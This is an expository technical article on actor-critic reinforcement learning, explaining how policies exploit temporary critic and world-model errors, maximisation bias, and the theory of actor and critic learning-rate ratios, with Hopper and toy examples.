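# How policies exploit the temporary errors of critics and learned models that lag behind them

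## What does it mean for a policy to outpace its critic?

A policy outpaces its critic when it changes faster than new experience corrects the critic's estimates. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward, and its policy is the learned rule that chooses an action in each situation. In many algorithms, the policy learns from reward only through a critic, a second learned function that estimates how much reward will follow from an action. The policy shifts towards actions the critic rates highly, while the critic trains on the experience the policy produces. A policy that outpaces its critic ends up following estimates that fit an earlier version of itself or that concern actions it has hardly tried.

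Other algorithms train the policy inside a learned model of its environment, and the policy can outpace that model too. Here, "evaluator" means any learned function the policy trains against.

### A robot that learns to hop

*Hopper*, a task from the Gymnasium library of simulated environments, has a flat, one-legged robot whose torso, thigh, leg and foot are joined by three hinges. Eleven numbers describe its state at each moment: the height of the torso, the angles of the torso and the joints, and the velocities. An action is a set of three torques, one per hinge, each between −1 and 1. After each action, the simulator advances by 0.008 seconds and returns a new state and a reward. The reward is 1 point for staying upright, plus the forward speed in metres per second, minus a very small penalty for large torques. An episode ends when the torso sinks to 0.7 metres or tilts by 0.2 radians,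 or after 1,000 steps, which is eight seconds of simulated time.

(There is more than one hopper. The version in the DeepMind Control Suite has an extra joint, keeps its reward between 0 and 1, and lets the episode run on after a fall. *Can we hop in general?* (2024) found that neither scores nor general claims about algorithms carry over from one version to the other, so it matters which robot a result comes from.)

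The quantity to maximise is the return, the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. At the common setting of 0.99, a reward 100 steps away, or 0.8 seconds for the hopper, counts about 37% as much as an immediate one. A hopper that earns 3 points a step has a return of about 300 if it never falls and about 55 if it falls after 20 steps. The aim of training is to find a policy π with the highest average return.

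### What the critic estimates

The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. Because that return depends on what the policy does after the action, the correct values of Q change when the policy changes. For example, a hard push off the ground might be worth 300 under a policy that brings the foot back under the body in time, but the same push in the same state might be worth only 55 under a policy that tumbles on landing.

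The classical approach is policy iteration, which *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) describes as alternating between two steps. The evaluation step computes Q for the current policy, and the improvement step builds a new policy that picks the action with the highest Q in each state. The policy cannot outpace its critic in this scheme, because each evaluation finishes before the next improvement begins. But exact evaluation is infeasible for a robot whose state consists of 11 continuous numbers. Actor-critic algorithms therefore approximate both steps with neural networks and run them side by side. The critic takes a small step towards the values of the current policy, while the policy, now called the actor, takes a small step towards actions to which the critic assigns high values. Their relative speed matters because the critic no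 longer finishes evaluating one policy before the policy changes.

How does the critic learn at all, when nobody can tell it the right value? One way is to let the hopper run until the episode ends and add up what it earned. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, notes that such sums are right on average but very noisy, because they contain every accident along the way. The usual alternative rests on the Bellman equation, which ties the value of one moment to the value of the next. After a single step with reward r and new state s′, the critic trains towards the target

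y = r + γ Q(s′, a′), where a′ = π(s′)

and a′ is the action that the policy would choose in the new state. This is bootstrapping: the target contains the critic's own estimate. Suppose the reward is 3 and the true value of the next moment is 300, but the critic puts it at 330. The target comes out at 329.7 when it should be 300, so 29.7 of the 30 points of error pass straight into the lesson for the earlier state. As Rawat puts it, the bias shrinks as the estimate improves. Until then it travels.

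Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, analyzed a critic whose updates each leave a small mismatch, δ, between estimate and target. The critic's value for an action is then the expected discounted sum of future rewards minus the expected discounted sum of future mismatches. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a constant mismatch of 0.1 per step adds up to an error of 10.

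### DDPG, the plain algorithm

*Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (Lillicrap, Hunt et al., 2015) combined these ideas in Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG), which many later algorithms modify. DDPG also needs three further parts.

The first is a replay buffer, a store of past steps. Neural networks train poorly on consecutive steps of a hop because the steps are so similar, so DDPG saves each step as a tuple (state, action, reward, next state) and trains on random minibatches of 64 steps. Its buffer holds a million steps and drops the oldest when full. At Gymnasium's step length, that is more than two hours of hopping, nearly all of it by earlier versions of the policy. Old steps remain usable because the physics has not changed. The buffer supplies what happened after an action, and the current policy supplies the next action a′ in the target. However, the buffer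 cannot supply experience of states and actions that only the newest policy reaches.

A target network addresses a different problem. If the critic computes its own targets, every update also changes those targets, and training can diverge. DDPG therefore keeps slow copies of both the critic and the actor and computes the targets from those. After each update, a copy moves a fraction τ of the way towards the original, with τ = 0.001, so it needs about a thousand updates to close 63% of a gap. Lillicrap and colleagues acknowledged that this slows the spread of value information, but judged the trade-off well worthwhile. On their own hopper task, which has four torques, they scaled scores so that random actions got 0 and a planner with full access to the physics got 1. DDPG averaged 0.68 over five runs, against 0.08 for a version without target networks. The best single runs were nearly equal,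 at 0.94 and 0.92, which suggests that on this task the slow copies mainly made success repeatable.

Last comes the rule for improving the actor. Torques vary continuously, so the algorithm cannot list all actions and pick the best. It uses the critic's slope. For each state in the minibatch it computes how Q would change if each torque rose slightly, then adjusts the actor's parameters so that its output moves in the direction of increase. This is the deterministic policy gradient:

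change in actor ∝ average of (slope of Q with respect to the action) × (slope of the action with respect to the actor's parameters)

If the slope at some moment of the stance is +4 for the leg torque and −1 for the foot torque, the actor shifts towards more leg torque and a little less foot torque in that state. The formula contains no reward term, so the actor learns about reward only through the critic.

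The formula also shows which errors matter. Adding 50 to every estimate would leave every slope, and so every actor update, unchanged. An error does harm when it changes the slopes so that one action looks better than another when it is not. This may partly explain why DDPG tolerated poor critics as well as it did. Lillicrap and colleagues compared the critic's estimates with real returns after training and found them accurate on simple tasks and worse on hard ones, where the algorithm could still find good policies. When an estimate exceeds the return that the policy actually obtains, the error is called overestimation.

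In one step of DDPG, the actor chooses torques, and the algorithm adds random noise so that the robot tries new things. The simulator responds, and the algorithm stores the step in the buffer. It then draws a minibatch, updates the critic once, then the actor once, and nudges the slow copies.

### Learned models as evaluators

DDPG is model-free, so it never tries to predict how the robot will move. A model-based algorithm fits a learned dynamics model, also called a world model, which takes a state and an action and predicts the next state and sometimes the reward. The policy can then practise in the model instead of the simulator. From a starting state, the policy picks an action and the model predicts the result, and this repeats for as many steps as the designer allows. The simulated sequence is called a rollout. For *IxDRL* (2023), a toolkit for analysing the behaviour of trained agents,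 researchers trained a hopper this way, using several models that each predicted a probability distribution over the next observation and reward. They used several to prevent model exploitation, in which the policy takes advantage of the inaccuracies of any single model.

A dynamics model falls behind in a different way from a critic. The hopper's physics doesn't depend on the policy, so a correct prediction stays correct. But a new policy visits new states and tries new torques, so the model has to be accurate away from its training data. A critic faces this distribution shift too, and its correct answers also change whenever the policy does.

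### What sets the relative speed

A designer has three main ways to make the policy fast or slow relative to its evaluator.

The most direct measure of how fast a policy changes relative to its critic is the learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter update. DDPG uses 0.001 for the critic and a tenth of that for the actor, but Fujimoto and colleagues used 0.001 for both when they re-tuned it. The learning rate also doesn't measure changes in behaviour very well, because a tiny change in parameters can turn a landing into a fall while a larger one may hardly alter the gait.

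The designer can also change how often each network updates. Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing Actor-Critic*, count updates per environment step separately for the actor and the critic. More critic updates mean more evaluation before the actor changes, while more actor updates make the policy greedier, committing it more strongly to the actions the critic currently rates highest. DDPG updates the two equally often, while its successor TD3, by Fujimoto and colleagues, updates the actor once for every two critic updates. The designer can also update both networks more times on the same experience. According to *R2R2* (2026), standard algorithms that learn from replay have kept to about one update per environment step to avoid overfitting, but recent ones tend to use about 20.

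Raising an actor's learning rate can affect training differently from giving it more updates, even though ten small updates move the parameters about as far as one large one. Shah and colleagues compared the two on a task built from a drinking-water plant, where the actor sets the parameters of a pump controller. They multiplied either the actor's learning rate or its number of updates by up to 30. The two changes had almost identical effects on policies that drew their actions from a beta distribution, which is bounded. With Gaussian policies and a high critic learning rate, performance collapsed when the actor's learning rate rose tenfold but stayed relatively stable when the actor made ten times as many updates. The pump task has no sequence of states and hence no bootstrapping, so the result may not transfer in detail to a hopper. It still shows that calling an actor "twice as fast" is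 ambiguous unless we specify whether its learning rate or its number of updates has doubled.

The remaining control is the amount of fresh data in each update, which is easy to overlook because it often depends on the size of the buffer. At one extreme, the batch actor-critic method in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) collects new episodes with the current policy, updates both networks from them and discards them. DDPG is near the other extreme. Once its buffer holds a million steps, a minibatch of 64 has only about a one in sixteen chance of containing any of the latest thousand. Vernade and colleagues, training a different simulated robot, used a buffer of 100,000 and minibatches of 256, so an average minibatch contained two or three of the latest thousand steps. Their critic trained on about forty times as many recent steps per update, with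 no change to any learning rate. For a dynamics model, the corresponding choices are how often to refit it on data that include the newest policy's behaviour and how far the policy may move between refits.

A policy outpaces its critic when errors about the policy's current actions appear faster than training removes them. Learning rates and update frequencies alone are not enough to determine whether this is happening. An actor with a high learning rate may be harmless if its behaviour settles quickly, and a critic that updates 20 times per step may still lag if it trains on data from older versions of the policy.

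### Errors that training removes, and errors that it does not

Suppose the hopper has learned to stand and shuffle, and the actor shifts towards a hard forward push. The buffer contains few such pushes, and the critic values one at 300, but the robot falls 20 steps later and the true value is 55. If we froze the actor, had the robot repeat the push many times, and kept training the critic on the results, the falls would enter the buffer, the targets would drop, and the estimate would come down towards 55. We call this error transient because further training on data from the current policy would remove it.

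Fujimoto and colleagues ran an experiment close to this thought experiment. They tracked the critic's average estimate on Hopper with slow target networks and with none. When the policy stayed fixed, the estimates settled similarly at every setting, though they were more volatile without a target network. When the policy kept learning from the current estimates, the runs with fast-moving targets diverged wildly. The divergence therefore depended on the policy changing as well as on how the critic was trained. The experiment shows that the estimates became stable under a fixed policy, but not that they became correct.

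The critic's estimates may stay wrong even with more training, because the target itself can be wrong. When TD3 computes the critic's target, it adds a little random noise to the next action to smooth out narrow peaks in the estimates. The critic therefore learns the value of a hopper whose joints twitch slightly. Researchers test the robot without this noise, so if its balance is delicate, its real return will differ from the critic's estimate. This error is lasting, because even if the actor were frozen, the critic would converge on the value of the noisy actions.

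Transient and persistent errors can look the same at any given moment, because both appear as a number that is too high or too low. They can be told apart only by holding the policy fixed and continuing to train the critic. This report covers transient errors because they are the ones for which the relative speed of the actor and critic matters. A critic with more time or fresher data can correct them before the actor has moved far.

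## How does a policy climb an error that its critic has not yet corrected?

A critic can be right on average and still lead the policy that trains on it towards overestimates. The policy moves towards the highest estimates, and an estimate is more likely to be the highest if its error is positive.

### Why the highest estimate tends to be too high

Suppose a robot has two actions, both worth 100, and the critic's estimate for each is independently off by 10, up or down with equal chance. Neither estimate is biased, but the higher of the two is 110 in three cases out of four, and 90 only when both errors are downward. If the policy always picks the action with the higher estimate, that estimate averages 105 while the action returns 100, an overestimate of 5 known as maximisation bias.

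Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, worked out its size for Q-learning, an algorithm without a separate actor that puts the maximum straight into the critic's target, r + γ max Q(s′, a′). If n actions are equally good and their errors are independent and spread evenly between −ε and +ε, the target is too high on average by

γ ε (n − 1)/(n + 1)

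With five actions, errors of up to 10 and γ = 0.99, the average overestimate is 6.6. The bias is largest when the actions are equally good, and it disappears when the best action is so far ahead that the errors cannot change which action ranks first. Thrun and Schwartz therefore expected the bias to cause more trouble in navigation, where many movements are about equally useful, than in games with few good moves. They trained a simulated robot to reach a goal past an obstacle. True values could not exceed 1, but one of their networks often produced values 10 or more above the targets.

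Errors don't have to be random to cause overestimation. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) considered m equally good actions whose estimation errors sum to zero but have a mean square of C > 0. They proved that the highest estimate must be too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)), whatever the source of the errors. One source they list is non-stationarity, meaning that the quantity being estimated is still changing, so the bias also arises from the temporary errors of a critic that lags behind.

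An actor that follows the critic's gradient never explicitly maximizes over actions, but its many small updates have much the same effect. An overrated action raises the critic's estimate just as well as a good one, and Fujimoto and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, these updates produce overestimation too. *MAD-TD* (Voelcker, Hussing and colleagues, 2024) describes the actor as conducting a quasi-adversarial search for overestimated values.

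### From one overrated action to many

In the hopper example, the critic values a hard forward push at 300 when it is worth only 55. As soon as the actor shifts towards the push, the critic's targets change, even before the robot has tried anything new. The target for the preceding step now includes the push's inflated value. With a reward of 3, that target is 300, when it should be about 57. With further training, the excess of 245 spreads to earlier steps and shrinks by only 1% per step, so 20 steps earlier it is still about 200. The actions that lead up to the push now look good too, so the actor shifts towards them.

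Then the robot acts on its new policy and falls. DDPG rarely samples any one fall from its large buffer, but the falls accumulate as the robot keeps pushing. The critic first lowers its estimate for the push, which lowers the targets for the step before it, and so on back through the episode. As the critic's slopes reverse, the actor shifts its actions away from the push.

A policy misled by its critic does not always recover. In *TD-Regularized Actor-Critic Methods*, Parisi, Tangkaratt and colleagues (2018) ran a deterministic actor-critic ten times on a problem where the actor had only two parameters and the critic was a linear function. Three of the runs never reached the best policy. Lasting error could account for some of these failures, because a linear critic may be unable to represent the true values. But the danger Parisi and colleagues describe, that a wrong critic can push the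 actor somewhere from which it never recovers, also applies to temporary errors, even if the critic later improves.

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) point out in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* that the loop can act as a form of exploration. If the critic overrates an unfamiliar action, the policy tries it and collects data that correct the estimate. Van Hasselt and colleagues are more cautious, because deliberate optimism adds a bonus to actions whose values are uncertain, whereas maximisation bias appears after the critic has trained on an action and its value looks settled. Their experiments on Atari games also suggest that the bias can do harm. In games where the estimates of DQN, a neural-network version of Q-learning, ran far above the real returns, its scores dropped when the overestimation began. A variant that chose the action with one network and valued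 it with another had less bias and trained much more stably.

### Why the correction comes late

Sometimes the buffer already contains the data needed to correct the critic's error, but the critic has not trained on it enough. Slowing the actor fixes this, because the critic gets more gradient steps before the policy changes again. The idea is older than deep reinforcement learning. Parisi and colleagues credit Prokhorov and Wunsch with a 1997 method that updates the actor only when the critic is sufficiently accurate, but warn that waiting for this may take many more samples.

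In other cases the buffer has no data that would correct the error. *For SALE* (2023) calls the value of an action outside the data "effectively a guess". Fujimoto, Meger and Precup isolated this problem from undertraining by training two DDPG agents on Hopper from the same buffer as it filled over a million steps. Only the first agent controlled the robot, so all the data came from its policy. The second agent did much worse in every trial, and its value estimates diverged while the first agent's stayed stable.

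Voelcker and colleagues found that missing data is also a problem in ordinary online training, where the agent collects its own data. They trained TD3 to make a simulated dog walk, set aside about 5% of its steps, and later reset the simulator to those states to see what the current policy's actions would lead to. The critic's error was larger on these actions than on the actions stored with the same states. More gradient steps per environment step made the critic overestimate more, and severe early overestimation took a long time to fade even though new data kept arriving.

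A slower actor helps with missing data if the robot keeps moving, with some random noise in its actions, between actor updates. The buffer then gains experience near the current policy, so the critic has more relevant data for judging the next small change. Running more critic updates on the same buffer adds no such data, and the critic's values for untried actions are still guesses.

The critic's targets can also be stale, partly because target networks lag by design. Delaying actor updates reduces this lag only if the target networks keep moving in the meantime, but TD3 updates them only when it updates the actor. However long the delay, they close 0.5% of the gap to the current networks per actor update. The delay gives the critic more time to fit its targets, but doesn't make those targets any fresher relative to the policy.

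Even without target networks, a target can be wrong because the estimate for the next state is wrong. *DisCor* (Kumar, Gupta and Levine, 2020) uses the term "corrective feedback" for the process in which a policy tries an overrated action, observes its true value and corrects the error. This correction works in a bandit, a task with no sequence of states, because the observed reward is itself the target. With bootstrapping, the algorithm can visit a state any number of times and still train its value estimate towards a wrong target.

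One example is a tree of seven states with rewards at its four ends. Every trial passes through the root, but only some reach any given end, so the estimates that all the others depend on get the least training. The network also generalises between states that look alike, so a wrong update at the root can spoil an estimate that was already correct. Kumar and colleagues proved that in a family of such problems, the number of updates needed can grow exponentially with the depth of the tree. In a separate experiment, they gave the algorithm every possible transition, so no data were missing, and weighted the transitions by how often the policy visited each state. For long stretches, error tended to increase in the states the policy visited most. In a bandit with true rewards as targets, by contrast, more visits went with falling error until the estimates converged.

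Updating the actor more slowly gives corrections time to travel back from the ends of the tree, but it doesn't make the policy visit those ends more often. Some of Kumar and colleagues' runs also settled with a large error, which waiting longer would not have removed.

### A worked example

A one-state problem shows how these delays differ in size. The true reward for action a is −a², so the best action is 0. The critic's estimate is −a² + wa, where w is the only number it learns, and its correct value is 0. Training starts at a = 0 with w = 2.

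The slope of the estimate is w − 2a, and the actor takes a step of 0.1 times that slope. The critic's error at a is wa. A gradient step of size 1 on half the squared error subtracts wa² from w, which is the same as multiplying w by 1 − a². In each round the critic takes K such steps at the old action while the actor moves to the new one. With K = 1, the first rounds go as follows:

- a = 0, w = 2
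- a = 0.20, w = 2
- a = 0.36, w = 1.92
- a = 0.48, w = 1.67
- a = 0.55, w = 1.29
- a = 0.57, w = 0.90

After that a falls. The table gives the furthest point the actor reaches for several speeds, and the true loss a² at that point.

| Actor rate | Critic steps per round | Furthest a | True loss there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.57 | 0.32 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| 0.1 | unlimited | 0.36 | 0.13 |
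| 0.01 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

No amount of critic training at a = 0 stops the climb, because the estimate and the true reward agree there whatever w is. The critic has no error to correct until the actor has moved to 0.2. The actor then takes its second step, to 0.36, while the critic is still training on the result from 0.2. If the critic finished before the actor moved again, the climb would stop at 0.2, with a loss of 0.04. Exploration noise would help earlier, because with random noise of standard deviation 0.3 added to the action, a single critic step at a = 0 would shrink w by 9% on average.

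An actor that moves a tenth as fast, with one critic step per round, does better than the faster actor with unlimited critic steps per round. The slower actor takes 27 rounds to reach its furthest point, and each round gives the critic a result from a new action. Ten critic steps on one result help less here than one step on each of ten results.

Slowing the actor lowers the worst loss but hardly changes the total. Each round multiplies w by (1 − a²) to the power K, so for small a the logarithm of w falls by about K times the loss in that round. The total loss while w falls from 2 to 0.2 is therefore roughly 2.3/K, whatever the actor's rate. Extra critic steps reduce this total, but a slower actor only spreads it over more rounds. The correction also slows as it progresses, because actions near 0 provide little information about w. With an actor rate of 0.1 and K = 1, a is still about 0.10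 after 20 rounds and 0.05 after 100.

At an actor rate of 0.5, a jumps to 1 in a single step, where the critic estimates a reward of +1 but the true reward is −1. The slope of the estimate is zero there, so the actor stays at the false peak for another round while the critic corrects itself, then returns to 0. The recovery is this quick only because a critic step of this size removes the whole error at a = 1. The example also makes the critic's task easier because one accurate result anywhere except at 0 is enough to correct w for all actions, and there is no bootstrapping.

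### Following the critic's slope or weighting samples

In the example, the critic's value was exactly right at a = 0, the only action in its data, but its slope there was 2 instead of 0, which sent the actor the wrong way. DDPG and its relatives generally have this weakness because their actors follow the critic's slope while their critics train only on values, as *How to Learn a Useful Critic?* (2020) explains. Na and Lee (2026), in *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing*, demonstrated it on a one-state task with actions between −1 and 1 and a reward of 1 only in a narrow band around 0.5. After training, DDPG's critic had irregular bumps across the range of actions, which made its slopes erratic.

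A critic's slope can even push a policy's actions outside their allowed range. Hausknecht and Stone (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Parameterized Action Space*, trained a DDPG agent to play simulated football, where kicks and dashes must have a power between 0 and 100. After a few hundred updates, the actor's outputs routinely exceeded their limits. With further training they headed for "astronomically large values", because the critic's slope kept pointing upwards. Hausknecht and Stone fixed this by shrinking the slope as an output neared its limit and reversing it once the output passed that limit.

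The alternative is to draw actions at random from the policy and make each one more or less likely according to its estimated value. This needs no slope, but on average it produces the same movement. If the policy in the example draws actions from a bell curve centred on a, the expected push on the centre is still w − 2a. More generally, Na and Lee show that the slope-following gradient is the limit of the weighted-sample gradient as the width of the bell curve shrinks to zero. At a larger width, sampling averages over narrow false peaks, but a broad error like the one in the example remains.

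Following the slope and weighting samples can still differ in reliability in practice. On the pump-control task, Shah and colleagues found that following the slope did badly with some policies that clip their actions to the allowed range, because a clipped action passes no slope back to the actor. Weighting samples avoided this problem. However, following the slope often gives less noisy updates, and neither method was better for every type of policy.

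It matters more whether the weights come from the critic or from real rewards. With observed rewards as weights, the expected push at a = 0 is zero and the actor never starts to climb. A mixture of 90% observed reward and 10% critic would keep a below 0.1 in the example, noise aside. When Shah and colleagues tried such mixtures on the pump task, relying on the critic alone made results vary widely between runs, and the 90% mixture consistently worked best. But that task gives its whole reward at once. For a hopper, the observed quantity would be a long, noisy sum of rewards that would have to come from roughly the current policy, so most of the replay buffer would be of little direct use.

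Some methods weight actions by the exponential of their estimated value, exp(βQ), which amplifies errors in Q. With β = 10, an action overrated by 0.3 gets about 20 times the weight it should. *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (2026) bounds the resulting distortion of the policy, and the bound grows exponentially with β times the critic's error. Lowering β reduces the distortion, but the policy then improves little even when the critic is accurate.

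Lin, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, compared both kinds of training on a fixed dataset, where no new experience can correct the critic. They marked out a region meant to hold 95% of the actions of a policy that only imitated the data. That policy placed 6.8% of its actions outside the region. An actor that climbed the critic's values, with a penalty for straying from the data, placed 16.8% outside, and one that imitated the data with extra weight on highly rated actions placed 31.3% outside. The penalty makes the comparison uneven, but the result shows that weighting samples can also push a policy outside the region. In both cases the critic tended to rate actions outside the region more highly than those inside.

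Lin and colleagues then left the imitating policy unchanged and used the critic only to choose among several actions that the policy proposed. Across 30 tasks, with one common type of critic, the average success rate rose from 48% to 68%. Choosing the highest-rated action still favours actions that the critic overrates, and proposing more actions gives the critic's errors more chances to determine the choice. But the choice no longer changes the policy, so one error cannot move the policy step by step towards the next.

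## How much faster must the critic learn, according to theory?

The classical convergence proofs require the ratio of the critic's learning speed to the actor's to grow without limit during training. Later proofs need only a fixed ratio, and one family of algorithms converges with the actor as the faster learner. None of these results gives a ratio that a designer could use directly on a robot, but they show which properties of a problem call for a larger one.

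### Two learners at different speeds

Borkar (1997), in *Stochastic approximation with two time scales*, analysed pairs of quantities that a program updates together from noisy data, where each update depends on both. For an actor-critic algorithm, let w be the critic's parameters, θ the actor's, and k the number of updates so far:

wₖ₊₁ = wₖ + αₖ × (correction to the critic, given wₖ and θₖ, plus noise)

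θₖ₊₁ = θₖ + βₖ × (slope for the actor, given wₖ and θₖ, plus noise)

Konda and Tsitsiklis (2000), in *Actor-Critic Algorithms*, applied the theory to an actor guided by a linear critic, one whose estimate is a weighted sum of fixed features. The step sizes αₖ and βₖ shrink over time and satisfy three conditions:

- The sums of αₖ and of βₖ are infinite, so both learners can travel any distance.
- The sums of αₖ² and of βₖ² are finite, so the noise averages out.
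- The ratio βₖ/αₖ tends to zero.

With αₖ = 1/k^0.6 and βₖ = 1/k, for example, the critic's step is 6 times the actor's at update 100 and 250 times at update one million. With αₖ = 1/k and βₖ = 1/(k log k), the critic's step is only 14 times the actor's at update one million. Both schedules meet the three conditions. The fuller proof in *On Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Konda and Tsitsiklis, 2003) also requires the sum of (βₖ/αₖ)^d to be finite for some d > 0, which rules out the second schedule.

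These conditions concern only the long run. They would still hold if we multiplied every actor step size by a thousand, so we can't use them to determine whether an actor is too fast at update 10,000.

A rough calculation shows what the separation achieves. If we froze the actor at θ, the critic would converge to some value w*(θ). Suppose each critic update removes a fraction αm of the remaining error, while each actor update moves w* by βv. The error settles where the two effects balance:

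critic's lag ≈ (β/α) × (v/m)

As β/α goes to zero, the lag does too. The actor then "looks stationary, as far as the critic is concerned" (Konda and Tsitsiklis), so it follows a critic that has nearly converged for the current policy.

The formula also shows that the required ratio depends on the problem. The speed v is high when a small change in the policy changes its returns a lot, as when it makes a hopper fall instead of land. The correction rate m is low when the data contain little information about the critic's error. In the earlier example with reward −a², m was zero at a = 0, so no ratio could have prevented the first wrong step.

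Even with unlimited time, Konda and Tsitsiklis's proof guarantees only that the slope of the policy's true performance comes arbitrarily close to zero again and again, which in practice usually means a local optimum. This holds for a critic that learns from long sums of observed costs. If the critic bootstraps, meaning that it learns partly from its own estimates, the slope is only guaranteed to fall below some tolerance, which shrinks as the critic relies less on those estimates.

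### What the critic must be able to represent

Konda and Tsitsiklis's actor weights sampled actions by their estimated value instead of following the critic's gradient with respect to the action. Its expected update is proportional to the average of Q(s, a) times the score function, the gradient of log π(a|s) with respect to the actor's parameters. Only Q's projection onto the span of the score functions affects this average, so the critic doesn't need to learn all of Q. But its features must span the score functions, meaning that each score function is a weighted sum of the features.

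Otherwise, even a fully converged critic can lead the actor to a poor policy. Suppose a one-state task pays 1 − a², and the policy draws actions from a normal distribution with mean θ and standard deviation 0.1. The best θ is 0, and the score function is (a − θ)/0.01. Suppose also that the critic has the single feature a, so that its estimate is wa, and that it converges completely for every θ. The actor's expected gradient is then w, which is positive for every θ between 0 and 0.985 and negative above that. An actor that starts just above 0 drifts to 0.985, where its average reward is 0.02 instead of 0.99.

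That error is lasting, so a faster critic would not help. If the feature is a − θ instead, the expected push is exactly right, at −2θ, even though the critic's estimates average 0 while the rewards average up to 0.99.

### When a fixed ratio is enough

The ratio doesn't have to go to zero if the errors of the two learners die out when each feeds the other. Consider an actor with one parameter θ, whose best value is 0, and let the true slope of the return be −θ. The critic's estimate of that slope is w, and it approaches −θ at κ times the actor's speed:

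rate of change of θ = w

rate of change of w = −κ(w + θ)

In this system, θ returns to 0 for every positive κ, without overshooting if κ is at least 4. If training starts at θ = 1 and w = 0, the actor overshoots by 16% of the starting distance when the critic has κ = 1, and by about 60% when κ = 0.1.

A further delay can make the loop unstable. Suppose the actor followed a smoothed copy of w that approached w at ρ times the actor's speed. The system would then settle only if κ + ρ were greater than 1, and below that the swings would grow. The critic would therefore have to exceed a minimum speed, which is fixed for a given ρ.

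*A Small Gain Analysis of Single Timescale Actor Critic* (Olshevsky and Gharesifard, 2023) turned this kind of reasoning into a proof for an actor and a linear critic whose step sizes keep a fixed ratio. Researchers call such algorithms single-timescale, even when the critic's step is several times the actor's. In the proof, each learner's error is at most a multiple of the other's plus a term that fades, and both errors vanish if the product of the two multiples is below one. The proof assumes independent samples, but Chen and Zhao later obtained a similar result for the correlated samples an agent collects as it moves.

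Panda and Bhatnagar (2025), in *Improving Sample Complexity of Critic-Actor Algorithms*, compare proven upper bounds on the data needed to bring the policy within a tolerance ε of a point where its performance has zero slope. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the bound grows as ε^−2.5 in a two-timescale analysis by Wu and colleagues (2022) and as ε^−2 in the two single-timescale analyses. Making ε ten times smaller multiplies the first bound by about 316 and the other two by 100. Because these are only upper bounds, part of the difference may come from the proofs rather than the algorithms.

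A fixed ratio may reduce stability. Panda and Bhatnagar note that separating the timescales guarantees long-run stability with probability one, a guarantee that single-timescale algorithms lack. Di Castro and Meir (2010), in *A Convergent Online Single Time Scale Actor Critic Algorithm*, had earlier proved convergence only to a neighbourhood, whose size the designer can control.

### Reversing the speeds

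In *Actor-Critic or Critic-Actor?* (2023), Bhatnagar, Borkar and Guin gave the actor larger steps than the critic, and the algorithm still converged. They used lookup tables, which store a separate entry for every state.

Their "critic-actor" algorithm imitates value iteration instead of policy iteration. While the critic's state values V hardly move, the actor has time to settle on the best action according to the immediate reward and the value of the next state. The critic then takes a small step towards

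max over a of the expected value of r + γV(s′)

Value iteration applies the Bellman optimality update repeatedly, and each full sweep multiplies the largest error in V by at most γ. The method never has to finish evaluating a policy, so it doesn't matter that the policy changes before the critic has caught up.

A fast actor is therefore not harmful in itself, but this actor differs from DDPG's in what it follows. In the version that Panda and Bhatnagar study, which maximises the average reward per step, both learners use the same error signal:

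δ = r − L + V(s′) − V(s)

where L is a running estimate of the average reward. Each actor update contains the observed reward and the observed next state of an action that the agent really took. The critic rates only states, so it cannot assign a high value to an untried action, as DDPG's critic can.

Errors in the critic's state values can still lead the critic-actor to a bad policy. If the critic overestimates the value of the state after a hard push, a fast actor will settle on that push. But the actor then reaches that state repeatedly, and the critic corrects that state's value in the lookup table without changing any other.

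Panda and Bhatnagar extended the analysis to linear critics and, with new step sizes, reduced the data requirement to ε^−2. Separating the actor's and critic's learning speeds therefore need not take more data than keeping them at a fixed ratio. The paper also reports competitive results on Gym tasks, including with neural networks, which its theorems don't cover.

### How much error remains at a given ratio

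Zorba, Šiška and Szpruch (2025), in *Convergence of an Actor-Critic Gradient Flow for Entropy Regularised MDPs*, give a more exact version of the lag formula. They treat training as continuous in time and add a penalty, of strength τ, for policies that stray from a reference distribution. The critic runs η times as fast as the actor. The part of their error bound that comes from the critic's lag is proportional to

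∫₀ᵗ e^(−τ(t−r)/2) × (1/ηᵣ) × |rate of change of w* at time r|² dr

where w* is again the critic that would be correct for the current policy. The bound grows with the square of the speed at which the correct values move, and doubling the ratio halves it. The exponential factor makes old errors count for less, so a burst of rapid policy change does damage that fades.

Their convergence proof needs a large ratio from the start:

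η₀ > 1/Γ, where Γ = λ(1 − γ)(1 − √γ)

Here λ measures how well the data cover the critic's least-covered combination of features, and it is at most 1 under the paper's assumptions. Even at λ = 1, the condition requires the critic to learn about 195 times as fast as the actor with a discount factor of 0.9, and about 20,000 times as fast with the common setting of 0.99. No one uses ratios this large to train a hopper. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so these figures reflect how conservative the proof is more than how fast a critic has to be. They do also reflect that errors take longer to correct when distant rewards count.

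In the main theorem, the ratio then grows exponentially, and the best policy found so far approaches the optimum exponentially fast in the actor's time. The critic's total work also grows exponentially, so the error falls only as a power law in that work. When the discount factor is small enough, Zorba and colleagues allow many other schedules for η.

More separation also has a cost when the data are noisy, because a critic that takes large steps follows the noise. Panda and Bhatnagar (2026), in *A Concentration Bound for Two-Timescale Actor-Critic Algorithm*, bound the actor's distance from its best parameters at every update after some update n₀, with high probability. With critic steps proportional to 1/t^ν and actor steps proportional to 1/t^σ, where ν < σ, two of the terms in the bound are

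n₀^(−(σ−ν)/2) and n₀^(−ν/2)

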